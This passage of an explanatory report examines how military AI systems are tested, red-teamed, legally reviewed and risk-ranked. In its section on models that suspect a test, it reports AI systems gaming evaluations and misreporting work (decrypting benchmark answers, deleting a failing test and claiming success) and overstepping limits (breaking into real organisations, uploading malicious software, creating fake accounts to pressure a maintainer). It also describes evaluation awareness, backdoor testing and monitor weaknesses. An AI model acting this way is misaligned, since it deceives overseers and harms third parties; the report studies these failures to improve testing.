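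To check the model alone, testers run it on examples it has never seen and count its errors. Pictures from the training collection would hide the desert-paint problem, so the manual requires a test set that shares no examples with the training data, includes unfamiliar conditions and stays hidden from the developers. Woodland pictures in that set would expose the problem, but only if someone thinks to include them. The guidebook acknowledges that there are generally no measures of how well test data match the conditions a system will meet, so testers have to rely on expert judgment.

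Testers may also lack the right to see the training data. The guidebook warns that standard contract wording on "data" may not cover it. Without access to the training data, testers can't confirm that their test set is independent of it.

**The complete system.** Next, engineers put the model on the drone, where it may have to run in compressed form on a small computer. The guidebook recommends adding parts one at a time, so that testers can trace a new fault to its cause. It notes that a dirty camera lens, for example, can degrade a model that did well in the laboratory. This stage should also catch failures like that of the Air Force's experimental target recogniser.

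The guidebook lists 13 human factors, such as whether operators know the system's limits and whether their trust matches its performance. It calls for measuring whether operators understand the information during sudden peaks in workload, and for testing with representative troops, "not engineers, contractors, or 'golden' crews". A handpicked crew may catch mistakes that an ordinary one would miss. A trial could also measure the error that seems to have mattered at Minab by putting outdated records into a target list and counting how many the staff notice.

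In the operational trial, the whole system has to work in realistic conditions. The manual also requires testers assessing how well a system survives attack to include data poisoning, evasion and attempts to extract information from the model. Live trials are expensive, and the most ambitious systems are still at an earlier stage. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) reported flight tests in Florida in which an AI agent flew a modified F-16 fighter under human supervision.

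The biggest gap in these rules is the newest systems. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning models, which learn by trial and error, until test procedures mature, and the guidebook leaves generative AI to a later edition. So the main US manual on operational testing did not cover the chatbots on GenAI.mil or the language model in Maven. According to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), Congress has since ordered a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including test procedures, and given the Pentagon until June 2026 to set up a team for it.

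Agents are even harder to test. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented test practices and found that they rely on assumptions that hold less well for agents. An agent chooses its own sources and tools, and one that remembers earlier work differs somewhat from the system that testers examined. Agents can also produce plans that are sound individually but conflict with each other. One might route supply lorries through a valley while another clears the same valley for artillery fire, and testing each agent alone would not reveal the conflict.

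Less is public about British practice. The Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in 2024. Richard and colleagues cite the ministry's 2026 definition of test and evaluation as gathering and analysing evidence to understand systems, improve them, and assure that they are safe and fit for purpose. The definition doesn't specify what testers should do at each stage.

Even within the US military, the services disagree about what counts as enough evidence. Courtney, a Navy officer, writes that each service sets its own sample sizes and decides which attacks to test. If the Air Force certifies a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the Navy doesn't have to look at the results before testing it on ship turbines. Some of that repetition is useful because ships are a new environment, but ignoring the earlier results is wasteful.

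### Attacking your own system

A red team attacks its own side's system to find weaknesses before an enemy does. The US military was late to do this for AI. In 2021 an Air Force officer, Rena DeHenre, returned from a fellowship at MIT and asked which organisation she could join to help defend the service's algorithms. A general told her there wasn't one and added, "You're it!", according to Defense One's *Vulnerabilities May Slow Air Force’s Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*.

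DARPA set up its SABER programme because researchers had mostly tried attacks on AI systems in laboratories where they controlled the data and could see inside the model, according to *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (DARPA, 2025). The programme's manager, Bastian (2025), stated in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that "operational AI red-teaming does not exist".

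In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian wants the red team to attack the whole system, and he names the surroundings, sensors and data links as weak points besides the model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) similarly argues that civilian red teaming concentrates on flaws in models and neglects how models, users and surroundings interact.

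SABER's plan has two nine-month exercises with four experiments each. In one, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle on rough terrain. In the other, it tries to make a drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The red team may combine physical objects, hacking, electronic interference and attacks on the model. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), it also gets different amounts of information about the target in different tests. Comparing those tests should show how much an attacker's knowledge matters. The red team has to consider several sensors, because a pattern that fools a camera may have no effect on a laser scanner.

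Bastian gives a formula for the red team's effectiveness, R:

R = 1 ÷ (w₁P + w₂T + w₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of creating the attack, scaled to be comparable, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to one. Suppose a vehicle that normally averages 20 km/h drops to 12 km/h under attack, so P is 0.6. If T is 0.5, C is 0.4 and the weights are equal, R is 2. If the attack instead cuts the speed to 8 km/h, R rises to 2.3.

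By the third experiment of each exercise, R should be 20% above its starting value. But in this example, cutting C from 0.4 to 0.1 would raise R by 25% without slowing the vehicle any further. Cheaper attacks are a concern because more enemies can afford them, but R alone doesn't measure how much damage the attacks do. Average speed is also an incomplete measure, since it might hardly change if an attack sent the vehicle quickly in the wrong direction.

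No SABER results seem to be public yet. BAE Systems had a $3.9 million contract by February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes taking part in field tests. Even if SABER succeeds, it will reveal little about chatbots, because it covers AI that recognises and classifies things, not AI that generates text.

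The Pentagon has also recruited likely users of chatbots to look for problems in them. Its AI office and the non-profit Humane Intelligence asked volunteers to test three language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice, using fictional patients. Over 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, and they reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes biases* (2025). Some findings concerned demographic bias, but the Pentagon gave few details and did not name the models.

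Doctors and nurses may notice a dangerous omission in a summary that a security expert would miss. The military exercise produced 800 findings, but the published account doesn't say how many attempts that took. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025) describes a civilian exercise with only 80 participants. Its findings are easier to interpret because it reported 376 unique prompts and six medically trained reviewers examined the answers again. The military exercise may still be more useful in the long run, because the Pentagon planned to turn its findings into standard tests for future products and to write a playbook for other departments.

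Red teams have the most trouble with data that an enemy poisoned long ago. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends government red-team exercises against leading AI companies, starting with full access to the system and then reducing it, but says it is unclear how to test for poisoning of the text used in a model's first round of training. The National Academies suggest a partial solution for systems that have software to monitor for falling performance. Testers can imitate a backdoor attack that makes the model fail and check whether the software detects the failure. This test doesn't show whether an enemy has already planted a backdoor.

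### Legal review of new weapons

A system can work as designed and still be unlawful to use. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it reviews new weapons under its own rules.

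Legal reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can direct it at military targets and limit its effects. The answers for a rifle can stay valid for decades, but for an autonomous weapon that uses the vehicle recogniser, they depend on test results. If the recogniser can tell tanks from tractors only in the desert, the reviewers will learn this only from the testers. An update to the model could also change the answers.

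It is less clear whether decision-support software needs a review. The Lieber Institute's *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* notes that humans still decide whether to strike. One argument against review is therefore that the software harms nobody until a person acts on its advice. Lawyers would also have to review maps and binoculars if everything that informs an attack counted as a means of warfare.

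However, the treaty covers more than weapons, and software that determines which buildings a planner sees first may affect who dies more than the choice of bomb does. That seems a good reason to review software that nominates or ranks targets, though not a chatbot that drafts leave requests. Governments rarely publish their reviews, so outsiders can't easily tell which software they cover.

A review might not have prevented the strike at Minab, because it examines a system's normal use, and planners can use Maven lawfully. Article 57 of the same protocol is more relevant because it requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, whatever software they use.

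### Simulations and wargames

Testers can use a simulator to try a system in thousands of situations that would be too expensive or dangerous to stage. In search-based testing, a program runs a set of scenarios, scores how close each came to disaster, and makes new variations of the worst ones. After many rounds, it may find a combination of low sun, a wet road and late braking that no engineer would have tried.

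Researchers have validated one such tool, OpenSBT, on automatic emergency braking for cars. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) proposes using the same search to look for jamming or false signals that would make a drone lose its way or misidentify a target. This is still only a proposal, and the search can find only weaknesses that the simulator can reproduce. If the simulator doesn't include wet leaves, for example, the search can't show that they confuse the recogniser. Simulation can also exaggerate a weakness, as it often did with the printed patches in the previous section, which worked much better on a computer than outdoors.

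The US Department of Defense manual tells testers to use simulation for rare and dangerous conditions, but two months later the department's guidebook described simulations as not yet ready for testing AI in realistic missions. It added that simulations already approved for conventional systems would probably need approval again for AI. The two positions are compatible if testers use simulation to find failures and don't treat a simulated test without failures as proof that the system has none.

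Wargames are better for studying decisions. Deadlines may have changed GPT-5.2's choices in Payne's games, so testers should run the same crisis with and without a deadline. But games between models don't show what a human staff would do with a model's advice. To find out, organisers could give half the staffs a list of options from a model, let the others write their own, and compare the orders the two groups issue. Games with human players take a lot of time and each produces only one outcome, so even a good series may miss rare mistakes.

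### Learning from incidents

Some faults appear only in service, and reports about them, including near misses, can help testers of the next version. A useful report would record the software version, the weather, what the screen showed and what the operator did. Maven's analysts confirm or reject the yellow boxes that the software draws, so every rejected box could serve as a test result without extra testing. But this would reveal only false alarms, because the software draws no box for analysts to review when it misses an object.

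The Pentagon's manual requires test teams to document unexpected behaviour, but no armed force seems to publish reports of its AI incidents or routinely share them with others. The withheld report on Minab is the most serious example. AI companies are sometimes more open. Richard and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures in their evaluation programmes in July 2026.

Public records of military incidents depend on the press. OECD's *UK Navy to Deploy AI-Powered System for Underwater Surveillance* (2025), an entry in an incident database, lists AI for submarine-hunting drones as a hazard on the basis of a newspaper article about plans to use it, although nothing had gone wrong. A real misidentification at sea would not appear in the database unless a journalist heard of it.

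An enemy could learn how to fool the system from a detailed report, which is a good reason for secrecy. Allies who use the same software can still exchange classified reports, and may already do so without announcing it.

The table shows which methods are most likely to find each kind of failure, and what they could still miss.

| Kind of failure | Methods most likely to find it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
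| Errors in new terrain, in new weather or with a new sensor | Independent test data, trials on real equipment, search-based simulation | Conditions that nobody thought to include |
| Too many false alarms because targets are rare | Operational trials with a realistic share of targets | Trials that include too many targets in order to save time |
| Invented facts and inconsistent answers | Crowdsourced red teams, wargames | The main US manual on operational testing excludes generative AI |
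| Staff who trust a wrong suggestion or an outdated record | STPA, trials with ordinary users | Months of routine, which a short trial can't reproduce |
| Sound parts that are dangerous together | STPA, step-by-step integration tests | Agents that users build or connect after approval |
| Printed patches, decoys and interference with sensors | Red teams such as SABER's, live trials | No public SABER results |
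| Poisoned training data and backdoors | Checks of the data, imitation attacks that test the monitor | Unknown triggers, and no settled way to red-team a model's first round of training |
| Hidden instructions in documents | Red teams that attack the whole agent | No published success rates for the Pentagon's agents |
| Weapons that troops can't use lawfully | Article 36 review | Unclear coverage of decision-support software |
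| Faults that appear only in service | Incident and near-miss reports | No known routine sharing between armed forces |

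## How much can testing prove?

A test can prove that a fault exists by finding it, but a test that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the system may be sound or a fault may, by chance, not have appeared. For simple systems, a short calculation shows how likely a faulty system would be to pass.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a recogniser has the same chance p of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent, so one result has no bearing on the next. The chance of passing a single trial is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers reject any value of p that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't reject solves

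(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After n trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, 300 such trials support a claim of less than 1%. A system with a true failure rate of 1% would have a 4.9% chance of passing all 300. The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct limit over repeated use, not the probability that the recogniser being tested is good enough.

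A failure rate just under 1% would still be far too high for a campaign of 13,000 strikes. Testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. A computer can process 30,000 labelled pictures quickly, but 30,000 drone flights would take more than eight years at ten a day. Browne and Bailey accept that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases, and they count on simulators to make this affordable.

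In the earlier example of rare targets, the recogniser could wrongly flag only about one civilian vehicle in 2,000 if 95% of its alarms were to be right. Showing this by the rule of three would take 6,000 civilian vehicles in a row without a false alarm. Even one failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and if engineers retrain the model to fix it, the 299 passes are evidence only about the old version.

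### How war breaks the calculation

Test trials are often less independent than they look. For example, 300 frames of drone video cover only ten seconds at 30 frames per second. Similarly, testers might photograph ten lorries 30 times each. If the recogniser gets either all the pictures of a lorry right or all of them wrong, the 300 pictures amount to only ten trials, which support a limit on the error rate of about 26% instead of 1%.

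Failures also cluster in the field. A dust storm affects every drone in the area, and those drones may all run the same model. A brigade that expects one error a week could get four in one morning, when nobody has time to check for them.

The trials must also resemble the conditions of use. If 290 of the 300 took place in the desert and ten in woodland, the woodland result again supports only "below 26%", however good the overall result is. Testers can correct for this imbalance if they know how much of the fighting will happen in woodland, but they can't take a random sample of conditions from a war that hasn't started. The war may involve burnt-out vehicles, smoke and columns of refugees on tractors, all missing from the test pictures.

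The calculation is least reliable when the enemy adapts, because a test measures the average failure rate over circumstances the testers chose, and the enemy will choose the worst one it can find. For example, if one pattern of camouflage netting always hides a tank from the recogniser but appears in only one test picture in 1,000, a test with 300 pictures has a 74% chance of not including it. Even a much larger test would show a failure rate of only 0.1%. Once the enemy discovers the pattern and puts it on every tank, the failure rate is 100%.

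### An assurance case for the vehicle recogniser

The number of trials means little on its own, so engineers in other safety-critical fields write an assurance case, which Richard and colleagues divide into claims, evidence and an argument. The claims are what must be true for the system to be acceptable for a stated use. The evidence is what people have observed about the system. The argument is the reason evidence from tests supports a claim about the system in service.

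Suppose a brigade wants to use a retrained version of the vehicle recogniser to direct artillery in open desert by day, with an analyst confirming each target. A simplified case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Where it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recogniser wrongly flags under 1% of civilian vehicles | It flagged none of 300 different ones | Rule of three | The test vehicles may not resemble local ones |
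| Analysts reject 95% of false alarms | They rejected 95 of 100 in a trial | They will be as careful in service | Tired analysts, long routine, the same blurred picture |
| The unit uses it only in desert and daylight | The software switches off elsewhere and at night | Location and time define the safe conditions | Smoke, dust and new enemy paint |
| The fielded system is the one that testers examined | The software files match | Identical software behaves identically | A new camera or a later update |

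The first row provides little assurance, although it looks like the strongest. If, as before, one vehicle in 100 is a target and the recogniser catches 95% of targets, then among 10,000 vehicles it would raise 95 true alarms and, at the 1% limit, 99 false ones. About half the alarms would be wrong even though the claim in the first row was true.

The case therefore depends on whether the analysts' mistakes are independent of the software's. If they are, the analysts cut the 99 false alarms to about five, and 95% of the remaining targets are real. The 300 clean trials provide no evidence on this, and neither does the analysts' trial unless it used false alarms that this recogniser produces. A reviewer could easily miss the problem, because both test reports are good and correct.

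The table also shows what to do about it. The brigade could run a new trial with the recogniser's own mistakes, require a second picture from another sensor, or drop artillery from the claim and use the system only to show analysts where to look.

### Why agents strain the argument

Richard and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that, for AI agents, the argument connecting tests to use is the weakest part of the case. They extracted 240 test practices from 26 public documents, mostly from US, British and NATO bodies, and interviewed about a dozen experts. For each practice, they asked what it assumes about the system being tested. They found eight assumptions and sorted them into four groups.

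| Group | What testers assume | Why an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | They can describe its possible behaviour well enough to sample it | It puts together new sequences of actions as it works |
| Specification | They know its inputs in advance | It decides which sources to consult |
| Specification | Its connections to tools and databases stay fixed | It can gain tools and further agents after approval |
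| Stability | Repeated runs are comparable | Each step shapes the next, so small differences grow |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes while its version number doesn't |
| Stability | Its objective stays fixed | It reorders priorities as the situation changes |
| Combination | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents pass each other text that they write on the spot |
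| Supervision | A person understands it and has time to step in | It works fast, adapts and delegates |

In one example, an agent proposes two unit moves. The first transfers a maintenance unit between two support areas. The second takes away the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack starts. A tester who groups similar cases and samples one from each group would put both under "move a unit" and might try only the harmless one.

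The combination problem can be severe. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43% of the time by using two models together, although each model complied less than 3% of the time on its own. Because the attack was deliberate, the figure doesn't predict how often a staff's agents would go wrong by accident. But it shows that good test results for two separate models don't establish that they are safe together.

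Richard and colleagues inferred the difficulties from descriptions of agents and test methods, without running any agents. They acknowledge that classified programmes may have solved some of these difficulties. The inference is convincing for memory and for changing tools, since a tester can't examine a connection that someone adds after the test. How much these changes alter an agent's behaviour in a real headquarters remains unmeasured.

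### The narrower claims that survive

Richard and colleagues then worked out ten claims, covering the first three groups, that testers would need to support. For specification, testers would have to show that the agent's mission is bounded, that they can recognise a bad sequence of steps even when the final answer looks fine, and that software checks dangerous actions against rules before the agent takes them.

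The claims about stability are that testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation, find its cause, and correct a false belief everywhere the agent has stored or used it. For teams of agents, testers would need to show how the team's behaviour differs from that of its individual members, inspect the messages between agents, trace a failure to its origin, and notice abilities or goals that appear only in the group.

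A broad claim such as "this agent plans supply operations safely" has no adequate support in the public record. Richard and colleagues think that four narrower kinds of claim could be supported if the methods mature:

- **A bounded mission.** The agent estimates fuel for road convoys in one region and does nothing else. Makers of self-driving cars already declare the roads, weather and speeds for which they have tested a car. A headquarters is harder to describe, partly because an enemy is trying to change its conditions.
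- **Correct steps.** Testers examine which sources the agent consulted and which tools it used, as well as its final estimate. Using another model as the judge saves labour, but in one study, rewriting an agent's reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%.
- **Enforced rules.** A separate program blocks any order to dispatch fuel that lacks an officer's approval. This is probably the sturdiest of the four, because it doesn't rely on the agent's judgment. But nobody can yet turn "respect the commander's intent" into a rule that a program can check.
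- **Known variation.** Testers run the same task many times with the same starting memory and report how far the estimates spread. If the answers range from 40 to 90 tonnes of fuel, an officer should know that before relying on one of them.

Richard and colleagues list no claims about human supervision. Evidence about it would require experiments with people, which they left out, and a measured baseline of the agent's behaviour, which mostly doesn't exist yet. This omission is important because armed forces usually cite human oversight as the main safeguard.

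### When test results expire

Evidence about an ordinary model no longer applies when the model changes. An army that updated the recogniser every month and wanted to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 each time would need about 1,000 trials a day without a failure. It doesn't always have to repeat every test, because a new map display, for example, doesn't change the recogniser's error rate, but someone has to decide which results still apply.

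Test results for an agent can become outdated even if the agent is never updated. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, an agent maintains a map of ships for a naval task group and passes it from one watch to the next, along with its own guesses from earlier observations, which it doesn't mark as guesses. After a few weeks, the agent's memory differs from the memory that testers examined, but its version number is the same, so the usual procedure doesn't call for a new test.

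Clearing the agent's memory every day would restore the tested state but remove much of the reason for having the agent. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system, periodically giving it a sample of the same live inputs, and comparing how the two systems respond. They also suggest approving a limited range of changes in advance, as medical regulators can. It is still unclear how large a difference should trigger a new test. Until someone settles that, an expiry date on the approval and a named person responsible for renewing it are crude but workable substitutes.

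### Models that suspect a test

The rule of three also assumes that the system behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. A bomb does, and so does the vehicle recogniser, which has no way to tell that it is being tested. Language models can infer from a task that it is a test, and sometimes behave differently as a result.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* described cases in which a model identified the web-search test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Its score in those cases did not measure how well it could search.

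Anthropic has since looked inside its models for signs that awareness of a test affects their choices. In its published results for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked the two in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little idea of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a tester needs to know which way to correct the score.

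Two other experiments suggest that a model's test results depend on what it is told the test is for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what one would expect if recognising a test made models behave better. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions.

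peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that it belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor hardly moved, from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative. It fits Hsu and Arnesen's result fairly well, though, because the added line also gave away what the test was measuring.

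Agents can also do worse work than they report. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe misreporting of success in around 2%. One agent that had been asked to convert a set of software tests deleted a test it couldn't get to work, then reported that the conversion was complete. By the rule of three, about 150 clean sessions would be enough to rule out a 2% rate, but only if the testers check the work itself rather than rely on the agent's summary.

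### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The models had to attack a fictional target and retrieve a secret from it. They were told they had no internet access, but an outside company that built the tests had left the connection open by mistake.

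In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In a fuller assessment that September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which its first search had missed.

The company first said that the models had mistaken the real internet for a simulation, basing this on what the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning. It later withdrew that explanation as too confident. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the targets were real, the model generally carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

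More tests of the usual kind wouldn't have helped. The first three incidents involved six of the roughly 141,000 runs that Anthropic searched, or about one in 23,500. Yet when Anthropic recreated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The behaviour seems to have been rare mainly because the situation was rare. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning because they had never included an exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution.

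The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident that month, although Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that AISI's testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

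Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the incident for the institute (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar but less pronounced results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model writes that everything is simulated.

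OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a less dramatic but perhaps more typical case. The company let some staff use a model built for long tasks and saw failures that its pre-release tests had missed. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added other safeguards and then restored limited access.

These results are not evidence about vehicle recognisers, and the rates shouldn't be applied to military agents either. The models in the break-ins ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But a military cyber unit might tell an agent to carry one out, perhaps with fewer safeguards than a commercial customer gets, so for such a unit the incidents are close to a direct warning.

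Military staff exercises use invented countries and tidy message traffic, so a model may well detect that the scenario isn't real. If a planning agent ignores a no-strike list during an exercise and writes that the targets are fictional, the testers should record a failure. If it respects the list, they should repeat the scenario with realistic data and no hints about what they are measuring. Reading the agent's reasoning helps, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make such checks possible are weakening.

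### Is this an unfair standard for AI?

No weapon has ever been proved safe. Armies rely on shells that sometimes fail to explode, missiles that sometimes go astray and officers who sometimes misread maps. It can therefore seem unfair to require software to undergo 30,000 trials or have a defence against every possible trick.

The objection is right about anyone who demands zero failures, since no amount of testing could show that. But conventional weapons have to meet a standard too. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that the Pentagon's safety rules already define how much risk is acceptable, and that this approach goes back to the engineers who first analysed nuclear risks during the Cold War. One of them, Chauncey Starr, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people. Requiring a targeting system to meet a limit set in advance treats it like other dangerous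 equipment.

The same standard can still require more evidence for AI, because test results are a less reliable guide to how it will perform in use. A factory can fire a few hundred shells from a batch and learn a good deal about the rest, because they have the same fuse and steel. Testing a tank-recognition system on three hundred desert pictures reveals much less about how well it will work in a forest. An enemy can also change a tank's appearance far more easily than it can make a fuse fail.

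A better version of the objection compares AI with people. In the Air Force's third planning experiment, the best tool's plans were viable about twice as often as the humans' plans. If that held in war, waiting years for perfect evidence would mean using worse plans in the meantime. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a standard because AI fails differently from people and less predictably.

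Software that only matches average human performance isn't good enough, since every unit that uses the same model shares its faults. The comparison with humans still matters, because a commander who rejects the software has to plan the operation another way. A fair trial would give the software and human planners the same unfamiliar problems, measure their worst errors as well as their average performance, and check whether the errors happen at the same time.

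## Which risks should be dealt with first?

Testing usually finds more faults than a programme can fix before fielding, so someone has to decide which to fix first. The US military uses a safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, that combines how bad an accident would be with how likely it is. This method works better for mechanical faults, such as a failing fuel pump, than for failures an enemy might cause, because an enemy can change plans and so change how likely a failure is.

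### Severity, probability and the matrix

The Pentagon issued MIL-STD-882E in 2012 for all kinds of equipment, including software. Under it, engineers start with a hazard, work out what accident it could cause, and assign that accident to one of four severity categories. The standard also covers environmental damage, which the list leaves out.

- Catastrophic: a death, a permanent total disability, or a loss of $10 million or more.
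- Critical: a permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
- Marginal: an injury that costs at least one working day, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- Negligible: anything smaller.

Next they choose a probability level, preferably based on measured rates. The percentages in the table come from an example in the standard's appendix, and programmes may set their own.

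| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

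Before a programme exposes anyone to a known hazard, an official has to accept the risk formally. Under the Pentagon's engineering instruction, DoDI 5000.88, the programme manager can accept low and medium risks, but the executive above that manager must accept serious ones, and the service's top procurement official must accept high ones. A system with a high risk can therefore still go into service if that official accepts it. The instruction dates from November 2020, and the Department of War's *DoW Issuances* still lists it.

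A representative of the users must also agree to any serious or high risk. This representative comes from the command whose people face the danger, so nobody in the process represents civilians, such as farmers who live near the front.

The standard has had one amendment since 2012, Change 1, which is incorporated in the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). According to Hales's *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (2023), Change 1 added a definition of civilian harm and an instruction for programmes to identify requirements for reducing it. The 2012 text already mentioned the public, but its opening statement of purpose listed only personnel, defence systems, property and the environment. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) connects the standard with the Pentagon's directive on autonomous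 weapons, which calls for reducing the risk of unintended engagements.

A full successor, 882F, doesn't seem to be in force. A Pentagon working group first looked for a civilian replacement among 31 standards and found only one worth evaluating. The group rejected it in 2022, partly because it had no mandatory matrix. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that the group's technical experts had found 62 gaps in 882E by October 2024, but that an 882F still needed approval. In May 2026 the Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited 882E with Change 1 in its own rules.

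### How much the software controls

Engineers can rarely say how often a program will fail, so the standard grades software by how much control it has. There are five categories:

| Control category | What the software does | How the vehicle recogniser could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls hardware with no time for anyone to step in | Picks the target on a jammed attack drone |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act | Aims a gun that a separate system can block |
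| Redundant fault-tolerant | Needs someone else to complete the command, with several independent safeguards | Proposes targets that two people check against other sources |
| Influential | Supplies information that people use in decisions | Tells analysts where to look |
| No safety impact | Has no part in anything dangerous | Counts vehicles for a training report |

Engineers combine the category with the severity of the worst accident to get an index from 1 to 5. If the software could contribute to a death, autonomous and semi-autonomous functions get a 1, redundant ones a 2 and influential ones a 3. Software with a lower number needs more analysis and testing. The standard warns against confusing this index with risk, because it leaves out how likely an accident is.

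This part of the method suits AI better than the matrix does, because nobody has to guess a failure rate. It also captures the change when a brigade lets the recogniser choose targets instead of guiding analysts. But an index of 1 calls for a review of the code, and a trained model has no readable rules to review. The standard's guidance treats missing evidence as a risk in itself, which seems right for a model that nobody can inspect. The Department of Defense has acknowledged that its system safety methods need further development for AI and autonomous systems.

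### Ranking four risks of the vehicle recogniser

Suppose the brigade uses the retrained recogniser to direct artillery and scans 10,000 vehicles a month. As in the assurance case, the recogniser wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles, and about five of these false alarms get past the analysts. We assume each leads to a strike that kills two people. The other figures in this table are also invented for illustration.

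| Risk | Chance in a month | Harm if it happens | Rating | Average deaths a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on civilian vehicles | Almost certain | Five wrong strikes, 10 deaths | High (frequent, catastrophic) | 10 |
| Faulty update | 1 in 200 | False flags rise from 1% to 5%, causing 40 more deaths | High (occasional, catastrophic) | 0.2 |
| Evasion by repainting | 1 in 500 | Unseen tanks kill 50 soldiers | High (occasional, catastrophic) | 0.1 |
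| Theft of the model from a captured drone | 1 in 20 | $500,000 to replace the drone and retrain the model | Serious (probable, marginal) | 0 |

Three of the four risks get the same rating, although one of them kills 100 times as many people on average as another. An officer with time to fix only one fault could not use the matrix to choose among those three.

The rating also depends on what the engineers count. Counted per month, wrong strikes are "frequent" and the risk is rated high. Counted per strike ordered, they are "probable", since about five in 95 are wrong, and the rating is still high. Counted per vehicle scanned, the rate is 0.05%, which makes them "remote" and lowers the rating to serious. The standard lets programmes count by missile firings, flight hours or years of service, provided they document the choice. A programme manager could therefore lower the rating without making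 anyone safer, and so avoid needing the most senior official's signature.

### Why a matrix can get the order wrong

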